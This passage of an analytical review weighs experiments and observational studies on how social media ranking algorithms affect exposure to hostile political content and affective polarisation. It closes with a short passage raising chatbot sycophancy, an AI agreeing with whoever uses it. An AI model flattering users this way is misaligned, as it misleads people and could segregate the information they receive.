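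This evidence is indirect, though. The model tracks retweets, not feelings, and it shows somewhat more segregation than the real data. It also treats what politicians and outlets post as fixed. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking what kind of post spreads, and the model leaves out this possibility.

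### Random posts in India

A chronological feed still depends on whom the user follows. Kalra's experiment in India avoided this by showing random posts to 2 million of its 8 million users. People on that platform rarely follow one another, so the old algorithm's influence on whom they followed could have little effect on the new feed. Users did not have to volunteer because the platform's terms of service covered their consent.

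Kalra's experiment tests segregated exposure about as thoroughly as an experiment on individuals can, because everyone in the treated group was shown posts from the same pool. Kalra focused on toxic posts, which here were political posts abusing India's Muslim minority, but the feed did not select posts by their content.

Personalisation had a large effect on who saw toxic posts. In the control group, users who had previously seen the most of these posts viewed 38 in a month, and those who had seen the fewest viewed 10. Replacing personalisation with random delivery cut the first figure by 49%, to about 19, and raised the second to 13, which removed most of the gap between the two groups.

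With the random feed, users with a taste for toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts of all kinds, and in a follow-up survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. They saw about half as many toxic posts as before but shared only 34% fewer. Across all treated users, the probability of sharing a toxic post after viewing one rose by 18%. Kalra interprets this as people seeking out what the feed no longer showed them. Users who had previously seen little toxic material did not share more of it when the random feed showed them more.

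These results suggest that the algorithm controls much of the supply of toxic posts, while demand for them comes largely from users. Kalra estimates that a 10% cut in the toxic posts people see reduces the number they share by only 1.6%. An experiment in the United States by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues implies that the same cut reduces the toxicity of what people write by about 3.8%. The two figures measure different behaviour and are based on different definitions of toxicity, but both are well below the 10% expected if people simply passed on what they were shown.

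The evidence that demand is fixed is weaker. Kalra's model treats each user's tastes as fixed, and the experiment began after the platform had already been showing people personalised posts. A month of random posts can show that a taste survives without the algorithm, but not whether the algorithm helped create it. Gauthier and colleagues raise a similar problem about followed accounts.

The treated and control groups had indistinguishable political attitudes, and the survey was precise enough to rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points. Random delivery reduced both harmful content and segregated exposure, so this is evidence against either one quickly polarising users. But Kalra did not measure dislike between supporters of rival parties. The users most interested in toxic posts also moved to other apps, where they may have found similar material.

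## Experiments that reordered feeds by what posts say

Several teams have run experiments that move particular posts up or down a feed according to their text, mostly while leaving the ranking algorithm on. This is more selective than switching the whole algorithm on or off. Supporters of both explanations can claim the results, as they can with any such demotion.

### How a browser extension intercepts a feed

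When someone opens X in a web browser, the page asks X's servers for posts, receives a ranked list and displays it. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can catch the list before the page displays it. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, compares the one that Piccardi and colleagues built to an ad blocker. It works in four steps:

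1. The extension intercepts the batch of posts that X has chosen for the user's "For You" feed.
2. It sends the batch to the researchers' own server.
3. A language model reads each post and scores it.
4. The server puts the posts in a new order and sends them back, and the page displays them as if X had ranked them that way.

This method does not require X's agreement. The extra processing delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first opened, so the researchers added the same delay to the control group's feeds.

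Browser extensions that reorder feeds work on computers but not in phone apps, where most people use social media. They also rearrange a list that the platform's algorithm has already chosen, so they cannot show what the feed would have contained without the algorithm.

### Demoting hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues used the method to test posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA posts). Their language model first picked out political posts, defined broadly enough to include news and social issues. It then checked each one for eight factors:

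- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisanship
- social distrust
- social distance from the other party's supporters
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

A post counted as AAPA if it expressed at least four of the eight. This rule is fairly strict, since a post that expresses only dislike of the other party scores one and keeps its place in the feed. Even so, about a third of the political posts that participants saw before the treatment began qualified, or 10.6% of all the posts they saw.

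The study ran in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. All identified as Democrats or Republicans and used X on a computer. At least 5% of each participant's feed had to be political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The researchers left feeds unchanged for the first three days, then ran two experiments side by side for seven days, each with its own control group.

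In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension demoted every AAPA post, and the treated group saw 91.2% fewer of them than the control group. In the second, with 529 people, the extension inserted AAPA posts that matched the user's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. The treated group saw 23.1% more AAPA posts than its control group.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | AAPA posts demoted | AAPA posts added |
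|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | Up 2.11 degrees (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06) | Down 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | Up 3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) | Down 2.56 degrees (0.59 to 4.53) |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | Down 5.05 points | Up 5.13 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed (0 to 100) | Down 3.68 points | Up 4.38 points |

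The changes in warmth did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, which suggests they were short-lived. Afterwards, 74.2% of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The two final-survey results are less secure than they look. Their confidence intervals nearly touch zero. The first has a standard error of about one degree, so only an estimate of about two degrees or more would have been significant, and estimates that only just reach significance tend to be larger than the true effect. But the two results come from comparisons with separate control groups, and the predicted effects were in opposite directions. If AAPA posts had no effect, the chance that both results would be significant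 in the predicted direction would be about one in 1,600.

Removing nine tenths of AAPA posts from view and adding 23% more had effects of about the same size. If dislike rose in proportion to the number of AAPA posts, the addition should have cooled people's feelings by only about half a degree. That is inside the interval for the second experiment, so chance could explain the mismatch. Another possible explanation is that hostile posts from one's own side matter more than the average hostile post.

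Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, including time spent and the number of sessions a day, and conclude that any loss to the platform would be small. But people whose feeds had fewer AAPA posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, against 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, against 0.74%. A drop of more than a third in reposts would matter to a platform, though the experiment was too small to show whether the drop was real.

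### Five alternative feeds on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the same technique to Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people and for up to six months. They ran a competition for new ranking methods, from which judges chose three. The team added two more that rely on Perspective, a text-scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, which helped to fund the study. The five methods were:

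- Promoting constructive posts. The system ordered posts and comments by their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones. This used the same six scores and subtracted scores for faults such as insults, threats, fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage.
- Challenging stereotypes. The system replaced the most political 20% of posts with ones that a language model judged ideologically surprising, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
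- Diverse approval. The system replaced posts about political or social issues with others on such issues that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. If these made up less than 15% of the feed, it added more.
- Adding news. The system inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics in the user's feed, up to 15% of what they saw. Half came from moderate outlets and a quarter from each side.

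The first two experiments only reordered feeds, and they were the only ones that also covered comments. The next two hid some political posts from the treated group and replaced them with others, and the last added posts without removing any.

The extension ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but people had been using the new feeds for between a few weeks and about four months when they answered the surveys. The first two methods started in early September and the others in October. The estimates combine answers from the week before the November election with answers from the last survey, in mid-January.

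The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation that combined thermometer ratings and comfort with having friends from each party, similar to the index in Beknazar-Yuzbashev's trial of hiding toxic posts. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Method | Change in affective polarisation, SD (95% interval) | Change in user experience, SD | Change in time on X, minutes a day |
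|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting constructive posts | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Promoting constructive, demoting toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | +0.48 |
| Challenging stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | −0.064 | +0.36 |
| Diverse approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | −0.51 |
| Adding news | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | +0.19 |
| All five combined | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 | +0.32 |

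Demoting toxic posts and adding news had significant effects on polarisation, and the other three methods did not. However, all five methods could have had the same effect, because every interval in the table includes −0.027, so the results do not show that only those two work. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods based on Perspective were not statistically distinguishable from each other, although they suggest that demoting bad posts may matter as well as promoting good ones.

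The combined result is only just significant. It was one of ten primary outcomes that the team registered in advance, and its p-value of around 0.02 would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. The thermometer gap on its own narrowed by 1.48 degrees, which was not significant at the usual 5% level. A question about the other party that appeared in the feed showed no effect, though few people answered it. Empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly, although the adding-news method was designed to increase that knowledge.

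The number of survey responses fell from 16,823 at the start to 5,700 before the election and 3,739 in January. Treated and control participants dropped out at similar rates, so the comparison between them is probably fair. But those who stayed were an unusual group, since the team had to contact more than 250,000 people to find them. They were also relatively light users. The extension recorded about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms, compared with an average of nearly 44 minutes on X alone in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues.

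The team announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which is partly true. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day (about 11%), while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes (about 11%). Across all three platforms, time fell by about 2%, which could be chance. The result on X is odd because its algorithm is supposed to maximise the time people spend there, yet four of the five alternatives appeared to keep people there longer.

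The new feeds lowered the user-experience index by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the methods that added news and challenged stereotypes. The index is based on whether people had learned something useful or made a meaningful connection in the past two weeks, and whether they had seen anything that upset them or that they thought bad for the world. Adding news had the largest estimated effect on polarisation but also worsened users' experience the most. Stray and colleagues suggest that the index fell because news can be upsetting and because both methods filled the feed with posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow.

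### Two more tests of engagement ranking

William Brady and colleagues compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which neither extension experiment did. They used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), they gave each of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and the third reduced the influence of extreme users by demoting very frequent posters and toxic posts and promoting constructive posts.

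Engagement ranking increased moral outrage in the feed by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. This is good evidence that engagement ranking amplifies outrage. After the election, engagement ranking also made users think that the two parties disliked each other more. A redesigned feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and users enjoyed Bluesky at least as much.

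The supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) shows that the main questions about animosity asked how each party feels about the other, not how respondents themselves felt. People could come to see everyone else as more hostile without becoming more hostile themselves. A published summary of the paper reports that the redesigned feed did not significantly change animosity, and that no feed detectably changed how extreme people's opinions were. The study used Bluesky, whose users lean left, so these results may not apply elsewhere.

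Jason Burton and colleagues studied beliefs instead of feelings, in an experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*. First, 500 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts covering six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts and stated their beliefs again. The researchers compared five ways of choosing the three posts:

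- at random
- by total engagement
- by approval from the reader's own political side
- by approval from both sides
- by how much the posts were expected to improve the group's accuracy

Personalised engagement ranking, which chose posts that the reader's own side had approved, left beliefs more polarised and less accurate than any other method, but readers rated these feeds as more insightful. Choosing posts that both sides approved increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and choosing posts for accuracy improved factual judgements.

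This is one of the few experiments that supports the distribution explanation in its original form. Every condition drew on the same 72 posts, and the worst results came from showing different posts to different camps. Ranking by total engagement, regardless of the reader's politics, did less harm. But the feeds were only three posts long, the researchers measured beliefs immediately afterwards, and the result concerns issue polarisation. The experiment shows that segregated exposure can shift opinions for a few minutes, but shifting them for a year is harder.

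### How the sizes compare

Stray and colleagues note that their effect of 1.48 degrees is similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found and the 0.96 degrees in Levy's experiment with opposing news outlets, and suggest that this line of research may be producing replicable results. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the studies used different measures. The data description for Piccardi and colleagues' paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, lists only one thermometer question in the final survey, about the other party. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties, which also shrinks when people cool towards their own side.

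About half of the longer study's effect seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party. Warmth towards the other party rose by 0.025 SD and warmth towards one's own fell by 0.028 SD, though neither change was significant on its own. If the change in the thermometer gap divides in the same way, people warmed towards the other party by about 0.7 degrees, a third of what Piccardi and colleagues found. The two results are still plausibly consistent, because participants in the longer study used these platforms much less and saw unaltered feeds on their phones. Similarly, the 0.96 degrees in Levy's study applies only to people who subscribed.

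These results do not necessarily contradict the earlier experiments with Meta. The computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello disagrees, saying in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the X experiment directly challenges the null result from chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. But an effect of 0.027 SD is far below the 0.12 SD that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out across all their attitude measures. Their experiment was more sensitive to affective polarisation alone, though, and would probably have detected an effect as large as the combined one here.

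A better explanation for the null results on Facebook is that those experiments barely changed how much hostility people saw. Demoting AAPA posts on X cut them from about 10.6% of the feed to about 1%, and people's feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.11 degrees. If the effect is proportional, each percentage point removed warms people by about 0.2 degrees. The chronological Facebook feed cut uncivil posts by 1.4 points, which would warm people by about 0.3 degrees. Cutting like-minded sources reduced uncivil posts by about a third of a point, which would warm people by less than 0.1 degrees. Neither experiment could reliably detect effects that small. This is only a rough comparison, because incivility and AAPA are different categories, but it explains the null results without assuming that Facebook is harmless or that anyone made a mistake.

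### What "three years" means

Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects to about three years of change in affective polarisation in the US, and Stray and colleagues equate theirs to about two and a half. These figures measure the size of the effects, not how long they last. The final survey on X took place the day after the treatment ended, and Beckwith notes that nobody knows whether the effects persist.

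The effects cannot simply accumulate either. If every week of extra AAPA posts cooled people by another 2.48 degrees, a year would cool them by 129 degrees on a 100-degree scale. More plausibly, a feed moves people to a slightly different level of warmth and holds them there while it stays the same. The longer study is consistent with this, since months of treatment did not produce a larger effect than a week did, although the treatments were different. It has no surveys from after the extension stopped, so it cannot show what happens when the old feed returns.

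If changes to feeds only hold people at a new level of polarisation, they have to be compared with other interventions over time. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 published studies that tried to reduce partisan animosity. The average effect was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, two to four times the effect of changing feeds, but it decayed within two weeks. Stray and colleagues say most of these treatments were one-off, and argue that an algorithm could apply a smaller effect to everybody indefinitely.

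A rough calculation supports them. If a 5.4-degree improvement shrinks steadily to nothing over 14 days, it adds up to about 38 degree-days (degrees of extra warmth multiplied by the days they last). A 1.48-degree change that lasts as long as the feed does would match that in 26 days. The comparison favours the feed by assuming that people don't get used to it, but it also understates the feed's effect because the feed experiments changed only what people saw on computers.

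Holliday and colleagues are less optimistic about easy fixes. They say in Olson (2025), *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, that interventions built on genuine dialogue are the most effective but are hard to scale, and they call for political leaders to change how they behave. A change of one or two degrees is also small. Even if the full 2.11 degrees lasted and applied to every American, it would reverse about a thirteenth of the fall in warmth towards the other party since 1978.

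### Which explanation the results support

Supporters of the distribution explanation can fairly cite Chenyan Jia, who co-led the X experiment and told Northeastern Global News, "We didn't remove anything" (*New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*). But this is an argument about the remedy, whereas the cause the experiment identified is seeing hostile posts.

The evidence favours harmful content as the explanation. Walter Quattrociocchi, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, says that interventions that "simply adjust ideological exposure often do little", whereas those that target animosity have a measurable impact. Most of the experiments on feeds fit this view. Cutting like-minded sources by a third for three months did not detectably change users' dislike of the other side, while a week with fewer AAPA posts did. The experiment that added AAPA posts also supports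 the content explanation. Those posts came from the user's own side, but other studies found that simply adding like-minded material did little, so the posts' hostility probably mattered more than their politics.

This content explanation is broader than the usual one, which is that platforms fail to remove posts that break their rules. AAPA posts made up a third of the political posts that participants saw. Refusing to work with the other party, or distrusting its voters, is ordinary political speech in most democracies, and moderators could not remove a third of political posts as rule violations. If such posts cause the dislike, better enforcement of existing rules would leave most of the cause in place. Gupta and colleagues claimed the same, though for a different reason.

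The evidence for the distribution explanation's claim about amplification is incomplete. Piccardi and colleagues think engagement ranking probably amplifies AAPA posts, because political posts got more engagement than other posts. But in their data, AAPA posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, so an engagement-based algorithm may favour political posts in general, not hostile ones in particular. The Bluesky results show amplification of outrage, but not that it made people dislike the other party. Nobody has yet shown both the amplification and its effect on dislike of the other party in the same experiment.

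The result from adding news fits the content explanation worst. That method did not demote hostile posts, and diluting them could not explain much. If 10.6% of a feed is hostile and news comes to make up 15% of it, the hostile share falls only to 9%. If anything warmed people, it was probably the news itself, which was chosen for its reliability and balance. Levy's experiment also offered news outlets, and its effect was of a similar size. The diverse-approval method also fits the content explanation poorly. It replaced political posts in the main feed, presumably including most of the hostile ones, but had the smallest estimated effect of the five methods, although its interval is wide enough to include a useful effect.

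None of these experiments separates hostile posts by which side they came from. A future experiment could demote only attacks by the user's own party in one group, and only attacks on that party in another. This would show whether people learn dislike from their allies or are provoked into it by their opponents. If they learn it from allies, showing people less from their own side might reduce it even without a hostility classifier, but if opponents provoke it, the same change could increase it.

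## What feeds show to different users, and who chooses it

People can learn to dislike the other party from allies' posts, or be provoked into it by opponents' posts, only if those posts reach them. Researchers can measure what reaches people without changing anybody's feed. Such studies show whether political camps see different things, and help identify whether users, their networks or the ranking algorithm cause the difference. They can test what the distribution explanation assumes about exposure, but on their own they can't show that differences in exposure make anyone more hostile.

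### Political news on Facebook in 2020

The largest of these studies, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), covers 208 million Facebook users in the United States during the 2020 election. It compares three audiences for political news. The potential audience is everyone who could have seen an item in their feed. The exposed audience is everyone the ranking algorithm showed it to. The engaged audience is everyone who clicked, reacted, reshared or commented (CITAP, *The 2020 election on Facebook*).

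The segregation index, calculated for each audience, is the average conservative share of the audience for items that conservatives see, minus the same average for items that liberals see. It is 0 if both groups see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common.

Segregation was already high in the potential audience, and it rose at each step. It was also lopsided, with conservatives alone consuming a substantial part of the news. Most of the material that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false circulated in that part, so on this platform one kind of harmful content was concentrated where exposure was most segregated. Lazer said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that pages and groups drove much of the segregation, more than sharing between individual users did.

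Solomon Messing, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, argues that the rise between the first two steps, which looks like proof that the algorithm builds filter bubbles, comes mostly from how the researchers counted. Segregation rose after ranking when they counted all links to a website as one item, but not when they counted each story separately.

An invented example shows how the two counts can give conflicting results. Suppose there are as many conservatives as liberals, and every story gets 90% of its audience from one side. Half the links people could see lead to a video site that hosts stories for both sides, and the other half lead to partisan news sites. The algorithm shows fewer links to the video site, so they make up only a quarter of what people see.

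| Way of counting | Segregation of what people could see | Segregation of what people did see |
|---|---|---|
| By story | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| By website | 0.32 | 0.48 |

When segregation is measured by website, a video site that both sides use equally looks perfectly mixed. If a feed shows less of that site, measured segregation rises, even though nobody's stories have become more one-sided. Messing suggests something like this may have happened on Facebook, perhaps because links to YouTube rank worse than Facebook's own videos.

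Messing used to work at Facebook, which is a reason to check the argument, but it relies on figures published by González-Bailón and colleagues, who also warn that counting by website can substantially understate segregation. Counting by story is better, and by that count segregation was higher from the outset and ranking did not add to it on average. Ranking slightly increased segregation for links shared by users and pages, and decreased it for links shared in groups.

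Supplementary results from the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook are consistent with this. Ranking raised the like-minded share of the whole feed, but Messing notes that it reduced the amount of political content from like-minded sources. Both can be true because the ranked feed contained less political content. Nyhan and colleagues found that like-minded sources supplied about half of the median user's feed, but much of that was family news and similar posts.

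So the algorithm probably contributed little to the segregation of political news in 2020, most of which was already present in people's friends, pages and groups. Messing and two colleagues had studied 10.1 million users in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015) and similarly concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing news more than ranking did.

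Critics of the 2015 study objected that these choices are not entirely the users' own. Facebook recommends friends, pages and groups before the feed ranks anything, so comparing what people could see with what they did see leaves out the effect of those recommendations. González-Bailón and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement. Nobody outside Meta can easily measure that effect, and this may be the largest gap in the evidence on who causes segregated exposure.

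Ranking also appears to have shown both conservatives and liberals more liberal material than their networks had shared, which made conservatives' feeds more mixed and liberals' feeds less so. Messing thinks conservative posts were more likely to break Facebook's rules, or come close enough for Facebook to demote them. If that is right, enforcement against harmful content changed the political mix of people's feeds as a side effect.

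### Ten years of followed pages and groups

Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, studied the same network over a much longer period. They recruited 1,115 Americans through a survey company and asked each to share the list of public pages and groups they followed. The lists covered 251,220 pages and groups, and the researchers collected 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 from a random tenth of them. They then used a language model to identify the political posts and place them on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

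About 18% of the posts available to the average user were political. Most of these came from news pages (44%) or pages about non-political subjects, such as hobbies or local life (31%).

The share was 12% for users aged 18 to 24 and 25% for those aged 65 and over. It was about 14% for Hispanic users and 20% for white and Asian users, and higher for men than for women. Younger and Black users had more left-leaning posts available, and older and white users had more right-leaning ones. These differences lasted throughout the decade.

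Zaman and colleagues describe the result as separate civic realities on one platform. That description seems too strong for the political slant of what people followed, since most political posts in every group scored between 40 and 60, and the researchers call the ethnic differences modest. The description fits the amount of politics better, since an older user could see twice as much as a young one. The survey recorded age, gender and ethnicity but not party, so the study can't show how far apart Democrats and Republicans were.

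Zaman and colleagues also estimated the effects of three changes to Facebook's ranking. They trained a statistical model on data from before each change, used it to predict what would have happened without the change, and compared the prediction with what did happen.

| Change to ranking | Political share of posts, relative to prediction | Number of political posts, relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|
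| 2016: more from friends and family | No significant change for two years, then up 9.1% after four | Up 4.2% in the first year |
| 2018: more posts that start conversations ("Meaningful Social Interactions") | Up 15.5% after one year and 22.1% after four | Changed by less than 1% |
| 2021: less political and civic news | No significant change | Down about 0.5% |

Facebook presented its 2018 ranking change as a way of encouraging conversation between people, but politics became more prominent. Zaman and colleagues suggest that the new ranking filtered out dull, non-political posts by Facebook pages but kept political ones because people argue about them.

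Their data can't show this directly because it records what pages and groups published, not what the feed displayed, and ranking acts only after publication. If the number of political posts stayed the same and their share rose by 15.5%, then the total number of posts was about 13% lower than predicted. The more likely explanation is that non-political pages posted less, perhaps because the new ranking had cut their audience. The four-year figure is even less reliable because the period includes the pandemic and the 2020 election, which a model trained on earlier years could not predict.

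For the same reason, the near-zero result for 2021 is weak evidence about what feeds showed. Facebook could have demoted political posts heavily without pages publishing fewer of them, and Zaman and colleagues cite other research that found news became less visible between 2021 and 2024.

Engagement data show similar shifts. *Engagement, Content Quality and Ideology over Time on the Facebook URL Dataset* (2024) identifies two points at which the gap between the news liberals and conservatives engaged with widened and the quality of that news fell. The paper tentatively links them to two feed updates. Total engagement rose after the first and fell after the second, so the widening did not simply track total engagement.

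### Posts that clash with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found something close to the reverse of a bubble on X. In a bubble, the algorithm should favour the posts that suit each user best. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected their ranked "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts. Participants also completed a standard questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and a language model scored the posts for the same values.

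The researchers then examined which posts from followed accounts appeared in the ranked feed. For each user, they correlated the user's ranking of the 19 values with how strongly the algorithm favoured posts expressing each one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the algorithm favoured the values in the same order as the user, and −1 in the opposite order.

| What Epstein and colleagues compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
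|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts favoured by the algorithm | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm then tended to favour posts that shared them less. The correlation across all users was −0.150, which is weak but clearly below zero. In a second study, the correlation was again about −0.2 for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans. The safest conclusion is that the feed clashed with Democrats' values and was roughly neutral for Republicans. Participants thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did.

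Epstein and colleagues explain the mismatch through replies. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a Democrat argued with posts that offended their values, the algorithm would show them more such posts, and they would reply to those as well.

The evidence for this plausible explanation is thin. The researchers observed 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, they saw only about 65 replies. They did not measure whether the replies were angry, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

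A simpler explanation is also possible. The algorithm most favoured posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. If it did so for everybody, Democrats, who tend to rank the favoured values lower, would get a feed that didn't match their values even if they never replied to anything. This would fit the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with.

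Some accounts of the study overstate its findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people engage more readily with posts they object to than with posts they like. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies.

X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded in a post on X. Bier confirmed that the algorithm had once favoured replies but wrote that this "is no longer true". Bier also wrote that the software that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. In the month before the paper came out, X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends. Bier said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

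That admission is probably better evidence for the reply mechanism than the 65 or so replies in the study, because X could see everyone's replies. Bier published no data on the size of the reduction, so outsiders can't check it. If the mechanism worked as Bier described, it was a flaw in distribution that a platform could reduce without removing any posts.

The findings also make experiments that rebalance feeds harder to interpret. On X, the accounts users chose to follow supplied fairly congenial posts, and the algorithm made the mix less congenial. Critics of filter bubbles would want users to see more posts that clash with their views, but the algorithm picked these posts because it predicted that users would react to them.

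### What users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured hostility directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected two sets of ten tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each tweet without saying which set it came from.

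The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 SD, and expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Results were similar when a language model labelled the same tweets. This is good evidence that engagement ranking showed people more hostile content than their choice of accounts alone would have.

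Users also reported feeling worse about the opposing side after reading the algorithm's tweets, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08 SD. This measure is closer to affective polarisation than any other in this kind of research, but users answered straight after each tweet, so it captures a reaction to a post that may fade by the next day.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets lower (−0.18 SD). Engagement was a better predictor of what would hold their attention than of what they wanted.

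Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the roughly 20 tweets available, with the ones the user had asked for at the top. It contained less anger and less partisanship than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from users dropping tweets by their opponents and tweets attacking their own side. The proportion of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same, and so did users' feelings towards both sides after reading.

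Ranking by stated preference reduced harmful content but showed users more tweets from their own side. It might do better with a larger pool, because polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce in a pool of 20, about half of which an engagement algorithm had picked. Milli and colleagues also tried a small adjustment, using hostility to break ties between tweets that a user had rated equally. This sharply reduced hostile tweets without showing people more from their own side. The adjustment resembles the feeds that demoted hostile posts, and it worked because many tweets were tied, so the researchers could choose the politer one without overruling the user.

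Stanford HAI describes a similar tool from Epstein's team, an extension that ranks posts by a user's stated values. Epstein accepts that the tool could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes.

### What users pick for themselves

Users' preference for their own side also shows up on platforms where they have more control. A 2023 study of Google Search in *Nature*, by Ronald Robertson and colleagues, used a browser extension to record which results people saw and which they opened during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. In both years, the news participants opened came more often from partisan sources that matched their politics, and more often from unreliable sources, than the news Google showed them. The same was true of the news they reached by other routes.

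This tests Pariser's idea much better than asking a few friends to search for "Egypt". In these data, the search results were less partisan than the people using them. The study covers one search engine and two election seasons, and it can't show how people came to prefer the sources they did.

YouTube is harder to study because a person who watches partisan videos gets partisan recommendations, and an observer can't tell which came first. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues got around this in 2024 with automated accounts, or bots. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real user, so that YouTube would treat the two alike. Some bots then kept copying the user, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

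On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users did, and the difference was largest for the users who watched the most partisan material. The researchers also had bots with partisan histories switch to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the old preference after about 30 videos, while the home page adapted more slowly.

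On this evidence, YouTube's recommender moderated partisan viewing, and people watched more partisan content than its recommendations would have led them to. Milli and colleagues mention other YouTube studies with similar findings, in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Recommendations can still change what people watch. When Liu and colleagues rearranged the recommendations on a replica of YouTube, viewing largely followed them. YouTube's own recommender happened not to be pushing people towards partisan videos in the period that Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied, which came after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The bots also can't show whether earlier recommendations had helped form the tastes they copied.

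### Chatbots that agree with everyone

A feed can only choose among posts that somebody has written, while an AI chatbot writes a new answer for each person. Two people who ask a chatbot the same question can therefore get different information, and there is no post for a moderator to remove. If a chatbot tends to agree with whoever is using it, which researchers call sycophancy, it could produce more completely segregated exposure than any feed.

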